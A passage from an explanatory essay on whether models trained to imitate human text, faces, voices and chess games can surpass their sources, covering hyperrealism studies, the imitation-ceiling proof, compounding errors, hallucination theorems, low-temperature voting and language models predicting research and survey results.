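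Part of the explanation has held up less well. About 69% of the faces in StyleGAN2's training collection were White, so it should reproduce typical White faces best. When Miller and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment, they found the effect for White faces (people judged 70% of the artificial faces real, against 52% of the real ones) but not for the others (51% for both). But *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse for faces made with Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, which produces images by a different method from StyleGAN2. The faces were Black, East Asian, South Asian and White, and the 172 participants judged about 74% of the real faces real but only 43% of the artificial ones.

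In this experiment, participants rated the real faces as less distinctive than the artificial ones. That fits the idea that typical faces look real, but it means that generators do not always produce faces that are more typical than real ones. Ivory and colleagues also cite newer work in which closeness to the average did not reliably predict how real an artificial face looked. It is hard to say what reversed the effect, because the generator, the mix of faces and the participants all changed at once. The participants also saw each face for under three seconds. They had first studied four real and four artificial faces with labels, and even this brief practice may have helped them.

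### Voices that only draw level

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, looked for the same effect in speech. They used a commercial tool to clone the voices of 40 people from about four minutes of speech each, then removed breaths and background noise from both the real and cloned recordings. Listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, a difference that could easily be chance. Ivory and colleagues used voices from the same set and found that listeners were right 54% of the time, only slightly better than guessing.

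Lavan and colleagues expected clones to be the voices most likely to seem hyperreal. Some clones did sound more real than the person they copied, but others sounded much less real, and the differences balanced out. This may be because a clone has to reproduce a particular speaker, including any unusual features, which leaves less room to make it more typical than a real voice. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports a similar parity for ChatGPT's pictures of celebrities. But artificial voices that don't copy a particular person aren't necessarily realistic either. When Lavan and colleagues tested such voices, listeners took only 41% of them for human.

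The setting may matter as well. *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors* reports that listeners to mindfulness exercises tended to rate unlabelled AI voices as human, and suggests that a calm synthetic voice suits the material. Listeners who expect a calm voice may find a calmer one more natural.

### What happens when judges learn

Whether a cue helps or hurts a copy depends on what judges believe about it. Suppose 30% of people write in slang, a model always does, and judges must pick which of the two is human. If judges think slang is a sign of a human, they will pick the model in the 70% of games where the person doesn't use slang and in half of the rest, so the model will win 85% of games. Once the judges learn that the model always uses slang, they will do the opposite, and the model will win only 15%. If its developers then make it use slang in exactly 30% of conversations,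 the cue becomes useless and the model wins 50%.

The same reasoning applies to any cue. A model that uses a cue more or less often than people do can win extra games while judges misread it, but loses extra games once they learn to read it correctly. Against judges who keep learning, no model is guaranteed a score above 50%, and only a perfect copy is guaranteed 50%.

Generative adversarial networks, the family that includes StyleGAN2, train two networks against each other. One produces images while the other learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. In theory this process ends in perfect copies, but Miller and colleagues' program could still sort StyleGAN2's faces from real ones with 94% accuracy, so training had left many detectable differences.

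People can learn some of these differences quickly, and some people notice them better than others. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025), participants saw pairs of faces, one real and one made by StyleGAN3, and chose which was artificial. Untrained participants were right in 42% of pairs, so they took the artificial face for the real one in 58%. Another group first had about five minutes of training, which pointed out flaws such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth and included ten practice faces with feedback. They were right in 48% of pairs, not reliably different from chance. Super-recognizers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, were right in 54% of pairs without training and 64% with it.

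Without feedback, judges may learn slowly or not at all. In the experiments by Jones and Bergen, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots reliably predicted who would identify the machine. The judges who did best typed nonsense or tried standard tricks for making a chatbot drop its instructions, but few judges thought to do either. Jones and Bergen expect scores to shift as people change their ideas of what machines and people are like.

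More convincing imitations can make people doubt real recordings. Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 real voices to two groups of listeners, along with an equal number of artificial voices. Listeners judged 81% of the real voices to be human when the artificial ones were a less convincing type, but 62% when they were clones.

Judges' preference for copies over originals matters for any progress curve based on human preference. Some leaderboards show people two answers to the same question, ask which they prefer, and convert the results into ratings like those in chess. On the chess scale, a 73% win rate puts GPT-4.5 with its persona about 170 points above the people it played against. Such a curve need not level off at the human score. It can rise because a model's answers have a feature that judges overvalue, and fall because judges have noticed. Developers also train commercial models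 to produce answers that people prefer, which encourages this kind of overshoot past the human score.

Some of the leads that models hold over people are real, though. The question "which of these is human?" has a correct answer, so a judge who learns more will eventually stop favouring the copy. Preferences often have no correct answer, so people who find a model's jokes funnier than a comedian's may not be making a mistake. Preferring a confident answer to a correct one, however, is a mistake that anyone can see by checking the facts. A leaderboard could separate real leads from mistaken ones by having better-informed judges repeat old comparisons of the same answers and seeing which leads remain.

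## The argument that imitation stops at the level of the people imitated

A judge's mistake can make a copy seem more human than a person. Such mistakes can't help an imitator on tasks scored by results, such as winning at chess, and there is a serious argument that on these tasks it will never do better than the people it copies.

The argument applies even to a model with unlimited size, unlimited data and perfect training. Pretraining rewards a model only for matching what people wrote, so this one would become an exact copy of its sources and make their mistakes exactly as often as they do. Real models are worse copies, so they should perform even worse. More computing power would bring them closer to the human level but never past it, and a graph of their skill would flatten there.

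David Silver, who led the team behind the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, defend a more cautious version in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities competently, but write that imitation alone "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks". They argue that developers have used up most of the high-quality human data, or soon will, and that new theorems and technologies lie outside anything people have written. An imitator also inherits its sources' mistaken ways of thinking. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in nature, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's laws. People moved past each stage by running experiments, which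 a pure imitator does not do.

Silver and Sutton also write of an "impenetrable ceiling", but theirs applies to systems trained to please human raters. A rater who judges a plan without seeing it tried may mark down a strategy better than any the rater knows, so the system never learns it. A pure imitator has no raters, so the limit on its skill needs a separate proof.

### A perfect copy scores the average

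Zhang and colleagues, who trained the chess models on games by mediocre players, supplied such a proof. It imagines *k* experts and a long list of questions. For each question, chance picks one of the experts, all equally likely, to write the answer. Expert *i* gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*). A model that trains on endless pairs of questions and answers reaches the lowest possible loss by matching the probabilities in the data, for the same reason that the divergence in the entropy-floor formula is zero only for an exact match. Each expert wrote an equal share of the answers, so the model learns the experts' average:

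*f̂*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*)

Now give every answer a reward *r*(*x*, *y*), such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An expert's score *R* is the average reward over the test questions. To calculate it, multiply the reward for each answer by the probability of giving that answer, and add up the results. The probabilities enter only through multiplication and addition, so averaging the experts' probabilities also averages their scores:

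*R*(*f̂*) = (1/*k*) Σ *R*(*f*ᵢ) ≤ max *R*(*f*ᵢ)

If three experts answer 40%, 55% and 70% of the questions correctly, a model that imitates them equally answers 55% correctly. Adding a fourth expert who scores 95% would raise the model's score to 65%, but the model matches its best source only if all the sources are equally good. This result applies at temperature 1.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the proof also needs every expert to be equally likely to answer every question. Suppose Ann gets 90% of algebra questions and 30% of geometry questions right, and Bob does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If each writes half the answers in both subjects, a model that copies them also scores 60%. But people mostly write about what they know. If Ann writes 90% of the algebra answers and Bob 90% of the geometry answers, the model scores 84% in each subject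 (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%). It beats both of them on the whole test at temperature 1, with no feedback on its answers.

The web looks more like this second case. The realistic ceiling in each subject is therefore the level of the people who write about it, and no single person reaches that level in every subject. A pure imitator could have much broader skill than anyone alive without being better than the specialists in any subject.

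### How small errors grow

Real models imitate imperfectly, and their errors can compound over a long task. A car trained to imitate a careful driver gets many examples of driving in the middle of the lane and hardly any of steering back from the edge. Once it drifts, it is in a situation its training barely covered, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell bounded this danger in 2010. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates their result for a task of *T* steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, its total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε. At each of the *T* steps, it has a chance of about ε of making its first error, and in the worst case it then gets all the remaining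 steps, at most *T*, wrong.

Suppose a program has to keep repeating the last symbol it wrote, either A or B, and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping to the other symbol at each step. After a slip, it repeats the wrong symbol until it slips again. A formula that Ross and colleagues quote for sequence prediction gives an average of 4.7 wrong symbols in 100 steps, from an average of only 0.1 slips. In 1,000 steps, the program averages one slip and 284 wrong symbols.

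The extra cost grows only in proportion to *T* if the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps and the learner has practised in the situations its own mistakes lead to. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed letting the learner act, asking the expert what to do in each situation the learner reached, and adding the answers to the training data. Pretraining has no such step, since people who write web pages do not correct a model's half-finished paragraphs. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was among those who suspected that compounding errors fundamentally limited language models.

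Newer results weaken the case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied learners that minimise −log *p*, as language models do in pretraining. The penalties for each step add up to the penalty for the whole sequence, so the learner fits whole sequences, not just single steps. If the learner can represent the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, and the total reward has a fixed range, the number of demonstrations it needs does not grow with the task's length. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between imitator and expert did not widen as the task got longer. Simplified experiments with text gave a similar but less clear-cut result.

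However, no model can exactly represent everyone who writes on the web. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the match is inexact, next-token training can pick a model whose error grows with the length of the text, even when a better model is available. The data contain enough information to avoid this, but no method that trains token by token can.

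The conclusion also depends on how one measures error. Rohatgi and colleagues used the Hellinger distance. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, used the Kullback–Leibler divergence and found that, given enough data, training gets close to the best available model at any length. But the divergence of a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token, so if a model is slightly wrong everywhere, its divergence from its source still grows with the length of the text.

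Compounding errors are a bigger problem for robots, which choose among continuous movements. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), their errors can grow exponentially, and no change to the learning procedure alone prevents it. The quadratic bound also still appears in work on language models. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) uses it to explain why imitators that operate websites go astray. For text, though, the theory now suggests that compounding errors mostly harm poor imitators, so they are a weak reason to expect good ones to stop improving.

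### Why a good copy makes things up

A language model that imitates its sources well can be less truthful than they are, even if they never make a mistake. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for what they call arbitrary facts, which no rule could predict. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday.

Suppose half the statements of this kind in the training data appear exactly once. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of a sample that appears only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. About half of all future statements about people's lunches will therefore be ones the model has never seen, and a model that matches the data must give new statements about half its probability. But it cannot tell which of the possible new statements are true, and there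 are vastly more false ones. Nearly half of the lunches it describes will be invented. In general, the rate of such inventions, or hallucinations, is at least

share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

Calibration here means that the model's probabilities match real frequencies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining pushes models towards calibration. If a model gave too little total probability to the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities up would reduce its loss, so training tends to remove the mismatch. The paper also extends the theorem to questions that the model may answer with "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should invent at least about 20% of birthdays.

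*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship empirically, but the strength of each factor varied so much between models and datasets that the paper draws only qualitative conclusions. More data may not solve the problem, because Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that, in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model that produces statements from outside its training data almost certainly hallucinates, however much data it was trained on.

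A system can avoid hallucinating if it gives up matching human text closely. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a database of answers and a calculator that says "I don't know" to everything else. It never invents anything, but it imitates human text very badly. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have had no training after pretraining. Later training often encourages guessing, because nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is, for example, more than 90% confident, then giving one point for a right answer and deducting nine for a wrong one. The theorem therefore explains why a copy can be less accurate than its sources, but it does not limit what a model can achieve once it is allowed to stop copying.

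### How imitation scaled in games

In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) measured how imitators' skill rises with size in eight Atari games. For each game, they trained an expert program by reinforcement learning, recorded about a billion samples of its play, and trained imitators with between 1,000 and 5 million parameters on those samples. The imitators' scores rose smoothly with the computing power spent on training. In seven of the eight games, the best imitators reached the expert's score, and Tuyls and colleagues did not expect more computing power to raise their scores further.

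They then turned to NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987 that generates a new dungeon every time, so memorising a route is useless. The expert was AutoAscend, a bot that follows hand-written rules. The largest imitators had 200 million parameters, and the training data grew to 55 billion samples. The best of them scored at least 1.7 times as much as earlier neural networks trained only on recordings, but still less than AutoAscend. AutoAscend scored about 17,000, while human players averaged around 127,000, so even a perfect copy of it would have played poorly by human standards. An imitator is limited by the level of its source, which may be far below the human level or, for a chess program copying Stockfish, far above it.

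Later NetHack research moved away from imitation alone. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) started reinforcement learning from the imitator that Tuyls and colleagues had built. According to *BALROG* (2024), a hand-coded program was still the best NetHack player in November 2024. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which trained language models on the game, describes the score as an imperfect measure because expert players can win while deliberately keeping it low, so it relies mainly on a measure of progress derived from human games.

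### When predicting is harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejects the argument's assumption that copying a text is no harder than writing it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he imagines a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The page's author only had to pick two primes and multiply them. A model that reads the list from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict the primes.

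There are 8,363 five-digit primes, so a model that can't factor and treats them all as equally likely has a loss of about 9 nats on the first prime. A model that can factor has only two candidates, so its loss is 0.7 nats. The order of the numbers does not affect the entropy floor, because the author makes the same random choices either way. But a model has to factor to reach the floor when the product comes first, whereas multiplication is enough when the primes come first.

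Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports what nature did, which the researchers may not have been able to predict. Writers spend hours or days on a passage that the model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each token. Even mistakes can be hard to predict. An actress who could predict your errors could play you convincingly without being as error-prone as you are. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human.

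Several readers on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the post, thought this went too far. One reviewer objected that the title makes a claim about what the models are, while the post only shows what they are trained to do. The reviewer added that the task of being a human does not stop at human intelligence either, since smarter people do it better. Another reader called the comparison of the two tasks invalid reasoning, although the broader conclusion might be true. One reply suggested specifying how well each task must be done before comparing them. For example, predicting the signals from your own eyes well enough to function as a typical person is clearly easier than predicting the next word on the internet almost perfectly. Yudkowsky endorsed a modest reading, that the prediction task is harder than matching human performance at it, which is also true of many things people try to do, such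 as playing chess.

The modest reading refutes the idea that pretraining stops rewarding a model once it reaches the human level. It does not show how far beyond that level pretraining will take a model, because the rewards can be tiny. If the training data contains one line of the prime list per billion tokens, learning to factor products of five-digit primes lowers the average loss by less than a hundred-millionth of a nat per token. By Liu's estimate, GPT-4 was 0.14 nats per token above the floor, so it had far more to gain from other improvements.

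Language models long ago overtook people at their training task, predicting the next token, and have beaten them in direct contests on the same text. Yet models that already predicted better than any person still wrote long articles that became incoherent. People predict poorly because the task requires knowing the habits of everyone who writes online. If the task is instead to write what people write, people are perfect at it by definition, and no machine can beat them. Anyone who uses human text as the standard of good writing is therefore assuming that models can't write better than people.

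### What a model knows and what it writes

Zhang and colleagues and Yudkowsky can both be right, because a model may have abilities that its typical outputs don't show. Suppose that in a certain chess position, 40% of weak players lose their queen to a trap. To predict such blunders across many positions, a model probably has to detect the traps. When sampled at temperature 1, it still falls into this trap 40% of the time, and its rating matches theirs. The proof is about the rating, and Yudkowsky's objection is about the ability to detect the trap.

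There is some evidence that language models have hidden knowledge of this kind. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers used a model's internal workings, its token probabilities or its answers to further questions to tell when it was making something up. The model had some information about which of its statements were unreliable, but the statements did not reveal it.

The proof also leaves more room than it seems to, because its "experts" are the sources of the text, not people taking the same test as the model. If the question is which two primes multiply to a given number, the source is a list of primes and their products, which is always right. A model that copied the list exactly would therefore factor each product correctly, even though the person who wrote the list might be unable to factor anything. If a user then gave the model a product from somewhere else, the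 model would have a skill that no human demonstrator had. Its score still would not exceed the source's, so the proof holds, but the source can be better than any person.

### The argument from information

A different version of the ceiling argument starts from information theory. A model learns about the world only through its training data, so its outputs can't contain more information about the world than the data do. This is correct. Mathematicians call it the data processing inequality. If *W* is the state of the world, *D* the data and *Y* the model's output, then

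I(*W*; *Y*) ≤ I(*W*; *D*)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If nobody wrote down what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch, no amount of training will reveal it.

The inequality does not limit deduction, because a conclusion that follows from the data adds no information to them. The product of two primes determines both primes, however long it takes to find them. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, though no person or program can work out all of these moves. The axioms of mathematics likewise determine every theorem that anyone will derive from them. Silver and Sutton are therefore too quick to say that existing human data cannot capture new theorems, since the data determine the theorems and lack only the work of finding the proofs.

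Kalai and Vempala similarly distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. Their theorem assumes that a model cannot tell true unseen statements from false ones, which is reasonable for what someone ate for lunch but not for arithmetic. A model may never have seen the statement that 572 is less than 120,523, but it can learn the rule that makes it true. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for models to get such systematic facts wrong.

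The inequality also applies to the training data as a whole, which contain more than any one author knows. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses largely from observations that another astronomer, Tycho Brahe, had recorded without finding the pattern. Nobody knows how many similar discoveries could be made from research that is already published.

The limit does apply to questions that existing records leave open, such as whether an untested drug is safe. A very capable reasoner could narrow down the possibilities and choose the most informative experiment, but someone would still have to run it. The argument from information therefore gives good reason to expect progress in experimental science to depend on new measurements, but it gives little reason to expect a limit on mathematics, programming or chess.

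### What the ceiling argument assumes

The proof that a copy cannot beat its best source depends on conditions that developers and users are free to change:

- The model samples at temperature 1. Zhang and colleagues also proved that if a copy's likeliest answers score higher than the best expert, the copy will beat that expert at any low enough temperature.
- Every expert is equally likely to answer every question. This fails when specialists write about their own subjects, and also when a prompt steers the model towards unusually good work. Zhang and colleagues mention a system called Decision Transformer, which learned from examples labelled with how well they had turned out. When its users asked for a better result than any in the training data, it could sometimes deliver one.
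- Nobody selects among the outputs. If a copy that is right 55% of the time makes ten independent attempts at a question, at least one will be right 99.97% of the time. This is very useful when checking an answer is easier than finding it, as it is with factoring.
- The model gets no outside feedback. Reinforcement learning drops this condition by rewarding answers that work, whether or not a person would have given them. If the reward comes from a real experiment, it also brings in information about the world that the training data did not contain.

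## How a model can outdo its sources by removing their errors

The proof that a perfect copy scores no better than the average of its sources holds only at temperature 1, where the copy makes each mistake as often as its sources do. If the sources make different mistakes, the right answer can be the most common one even when most of them get the question wrong. A model that always gives the most common answer can then score higher than every source it learned from.

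### Lowering the temperature holds a vote

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a chess position, and 15% choose each of four worse moves. A model that copies these players perfectly finds the best move 40% of the time when sampled at temperature 1. Dividing the model's raw scores by the temperature has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At temperature 0.5 this means squaring each probability, which gives 0.16 for the best move and 0.0225 for each of the others. These add up to 0.25, so the best move's share rises to 0.16/0.25, or 64%. At temperature 0 the model always plays the best move.

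Now suppose instead that 45% of players fall for the same tempting mistake, 35% find the best move, and the remaining 20% divide evenly among four other moves. The same procedure gives a very different result:

| Temperature | Best move, if mistakes are scattered | Best move, if one mistake is popular |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 37% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 27% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 7% |
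| 0 | 100% | 0% |

In the second case, lowering the temperature a little helps slightly because the probabilities of rare mistakes shrink fastest. Lowering it further shifts probability from the best move to the popular mistake.

Sampling at temperature 0 is therefore a vote among the sources, as Zhang and colleagues prove, and the option with the most support wins even without a majority. It can also remove errors from a single person's play. Suppose a player with 30 legal moves picks one at random nine times in ten and plays the best move the rest of the time. The best move comes up 13% of the time and every other move 3%, so a model that copies this player always chooses the best move at temperature 0.

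Specialists can correct each other in the same way. Suppose ten people take a multiple-choice test on ten subjects, with four options per question. Each person always answers correctly in a different subject and guesses in the other nine. Everyone scores 32.5% on average, and so does a model that perfectly copies the group's distribution of answers and samples at temperature 1. But in every subject the right option gets 32.5% of the answers and each wrong option only 22.5%, so at temperature 0 the model answers every question correctly.

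With language models, the vote is over the next token rather than the whole answer, so a wrong answer can win even when most sources are right. Suppose 60% of writers answer a question correctly but start their sentences in six different ways, 10% each, while the 40% who are wrong all start with the same word. At temperature 0 the model begins with that word and gives the wrong answer. If a program instead sampled 100 complete answers at temperature 1 and counted them by meaning, the right answer would win about 97% of the time. Lower temperatures still often help with language. When Zhang and colleagues tested language models with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages, the answers improved as the temperature fell.

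### How much the vote is worth in chess

Zhang and colleagues trained three chess models, each with 50 million parameters, on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. They drew the games from about a billion played on Lichess between January and October 2023. To measure the models' strength, they first rated three levels of Stockfish at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 by having them play several hundred games against Maia programs on Lichess. Each model then played 100 games against each level, and it lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

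The models capped at 1000 and 1300, which both reached about 1500, beat the best players in their data only at low temperatures, as the proof predicts. To find the source of the gain, the team took 100 games by the model capped at 1000 and compared each move with 100 moves the same model produced at temperature 1 in the same position. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. Most of the gain in winning chances came from a few positions, in some of which it exceeded 5 points. This makes sense if weak players play reasonably well until they blunder at a critical moment, and different players blunder in different ways.

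Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model trained on games capped at a 1500 rating failed to beat its sources because those games were not varied enough. They measured how unpredictable players' moves were in positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Moves were most varied in the games capped at 1000 and least varied in those capped at 1500. They reason that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does the same.

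This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm with three models. The method covers only common positions, mostly openings and endgames, because nearly every position in the middle of a game is unique. It also measures variety in general, whereas the vote depends on whether the best move is more popular than any single mistake. No model got much beyond 1500, so the limit might lie in the models themselves, which played without being shown the board.

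Maia 1100 learned only from players rated 1100 to 1200, so its training data included no strong players. When it always plays the move it predicts is most likely, its rating is about 400 points above the top of that range. A player with that advantage should score about ten points out of eleven against the people it imitates, although ratings from different groups of players are only roughly comparable.

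### Giving better players more votes

A simple vote gives a beginner's move as much weight as a master's. The method that Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) propose in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* estimates how good each demonstrator is and weights the examples accordingly. It requires no ratings or scores, only a record of who produced which example. It assumes that demonstrator *i* follows the best policy π\* with probability ρᵢ and otherwise acts at random, so that the chance of action *a* in situation *s* is

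πᵢ(*a*|*s*) = ρᵢ π\*(*a*|*s*) + (1 − ρᵢ)/*A*

where *A* is the number of possible actions. Training adjusts π\* and all the ρᵢ together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. People who usually agree with the emerging consensus get a high ρ, which gives their actions more influence on the consensus.

In one simulated task, a program had to cross a grid without hitting obstacles, for a reward of just under 1. It learned from ten demonstrators, nine of whom acted almost entirely at random. Ordinary imitation scored 0.18, while the new method, which estimates the demonstrators' expertise, scored 0.91. The team also applied the method to chess endgames by players in five rating groups. Although the ratings weren't supplied, the estimated expertise rose from the weakest group to the strongest.

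Another experiment tested whether the method could beat the best demonstrator. Three demonstrators, each an expert at one of three tasks, gave examples of all three. When each acted almost at random outside their specialty, the best demonstrator scored 0.44 across the tasks and the program scored 0.70. When each acted correctly at least half the time outside their specialty, the program scored 0.86, slightly below the best demonstrator's 0.90, because there was less error to remove.

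The method's weakness is its assumption that mistakes are random. If nine out of ten demonstrators made the same mistake, the method would tend to treat that mistake as the best policy and the one person who avoided it as incompetent.

Web pages rarely include a measure of the author's skill, but language models appear to weight sources by reliability to some extent. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models learned more from sources whose claims other training examples had confirmed than from unreliable ones. A model that does this can favor a reliable minority of sources over a careless majority.

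### Facts that no document states

Voting requires several people to have given the right answer, but a model can sometimes learn a fact that no one in its training data stated. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, extra training on thousands of statements such as "The geodesic distance between City 50337 and Sydney is 16,900 km". The model learned that City 50337 was Paris, although no statement said so.

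The distance from a known city places a hidden city somewhere on a circle, and three such distances are usually enough to fix its position. This task was harder because the distances contained random errors and the known cities were all at least 2,000 km away. The model had to combine many distances to cancel the errors, and it had about 5,000 for each of five hidden cities. When asked which city a code name stood for, it answered correctly 56% of the time without writing out any reasoning. When choosing a typical food of the hidden city from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%.

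The model apparently worked out the locations during training. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed when given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt instead.

Another task tested whether models could average out chance. Each training example was a single flip of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. Models trained on the 80% coin gave more probability to a bias of 0.8 than models trained on the 70% coin, and this difference correctly classified 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. But the models' direct answers about the bias were not very accurate. In a separate task, models saw inputs and outputs of simple functions, such as adding 14, and could often write down the function's definition.

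Treutlein and colleagues describe the ability as unreliable. Models often failed on more complicated functions, and the researchers had built each dataset around the fact to be inferred, whereas the clues to a real discovery would be spread among billions of irrelevant pages. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they tried with both, and models released since these 2024 results are far more capable. The experiments show that training by imitation alone can produce knowledge that none of the imitated documents contains.

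### Predicting the results of experiments

A scientific literature is full of clues of this kind, most of them noisy. Individual studies can be wrong, and no one has time to read them all. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could use this literature to predict new findings. Neuroscientists rewrote abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 to give a different result, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases". This produced 200 pairs of real and altered abstracts. The 171 human participants, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, chose the version they thought was real. A model's choice was the version with the lower average loss per token.

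The models were right 81.4% of the time on average, and the people 63.4%. The human score rose to just 66.2% when counting only answers from people who rated themselves in the top fifth for expertise on the item.

Luo and colleagues found no signs that the models had memorised the abstracts, and the models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones. A small model they trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, excluding the test items, also beat the experts. Awkward wording in the edited sentences cannot explain most of the result, because the models did much worse when they were given only the sentences that differed, without the background and methods.

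Models fresh from pretraining did better than versions that developers had trained further for conversation, which suggests the ability comes from imitation. The same ability produces hallucinations. When a model blends many papers into a plausible finding, the result is an error if someone asked what a particular paper found, but a prediction if nobody has run the experiment yet. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards also excelled at the test, so the blending need not resemble human reading.

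Later work shows how much the lead over experts depends on comparing the model with one person at a time. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 measured effects. They prompted GPT-4 to answer as members of such samples would, and compared its simulated answers across the experimental conditions. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, including in studies that were not public when its training data ended. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), put the correlation at 0.85. But pooled human forecasts were about as accurate. Across a further 606 effects from very large studies, the correlations were lower, and again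 similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

Pooling forecasts cancels individual errors, much as training on many authors does. The two studies cover different fields and use different tests, so they are only loosely comparable, but their results are what one would expect if much of a model's lead over a single expert comes from averaging. A group of experts can get the same benefit by averaging their own opinions.

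### More like a person than that person is

A model that removes the random part of human behaviour can in principle match a person's answers more closely than that person does when asked again. People asked the same survey question twice often give different answers because they misread it, were distracted, or had no firm opinion. Psychologists treat each answer as a stable true score plus random noise.

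Suppose a group's answers to a question have a variance of 100, of which 64 comes from differences in people's true scores and 36 from noise. If the same people answer again, the two sets of answers share only the true scores, so they correlate at 64/100, or 0.64. A model that knew everyone's true score would produce answers with a variance of 64, all of it shared with the recorded answers. Its correlation with them would be 64/(√64 × √100), or 0.80. This is higher because the model's answers contain no noise, while both sets of human answers do. In general, if people's answers correlate with their own retest at *r*, their true scores would correlate with those answers at √*r*, which is always higher when *r* is between 0 and 1. The value √*r* is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation any predictor could reach.

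The same thing happens when the measure is the percentage of matching answers. Someone who randomly says "yes" to a question 80% of the time will match their own earlier answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always says "yes" will match it 80% of the time. As in the chess example, the person is sampling at temperature 1 and the model at temperature 0.

The most detailed test of how close models come to this ceiling is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on Americans' attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they did everything except the interview again. The researchers gave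 a language model information about each person and had it answer as that person would. An earlier analysis used GPT-4o, and the current one uses Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often each method matched the person's first answers on 150 survey questions:

| Method | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
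| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model with extra training on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

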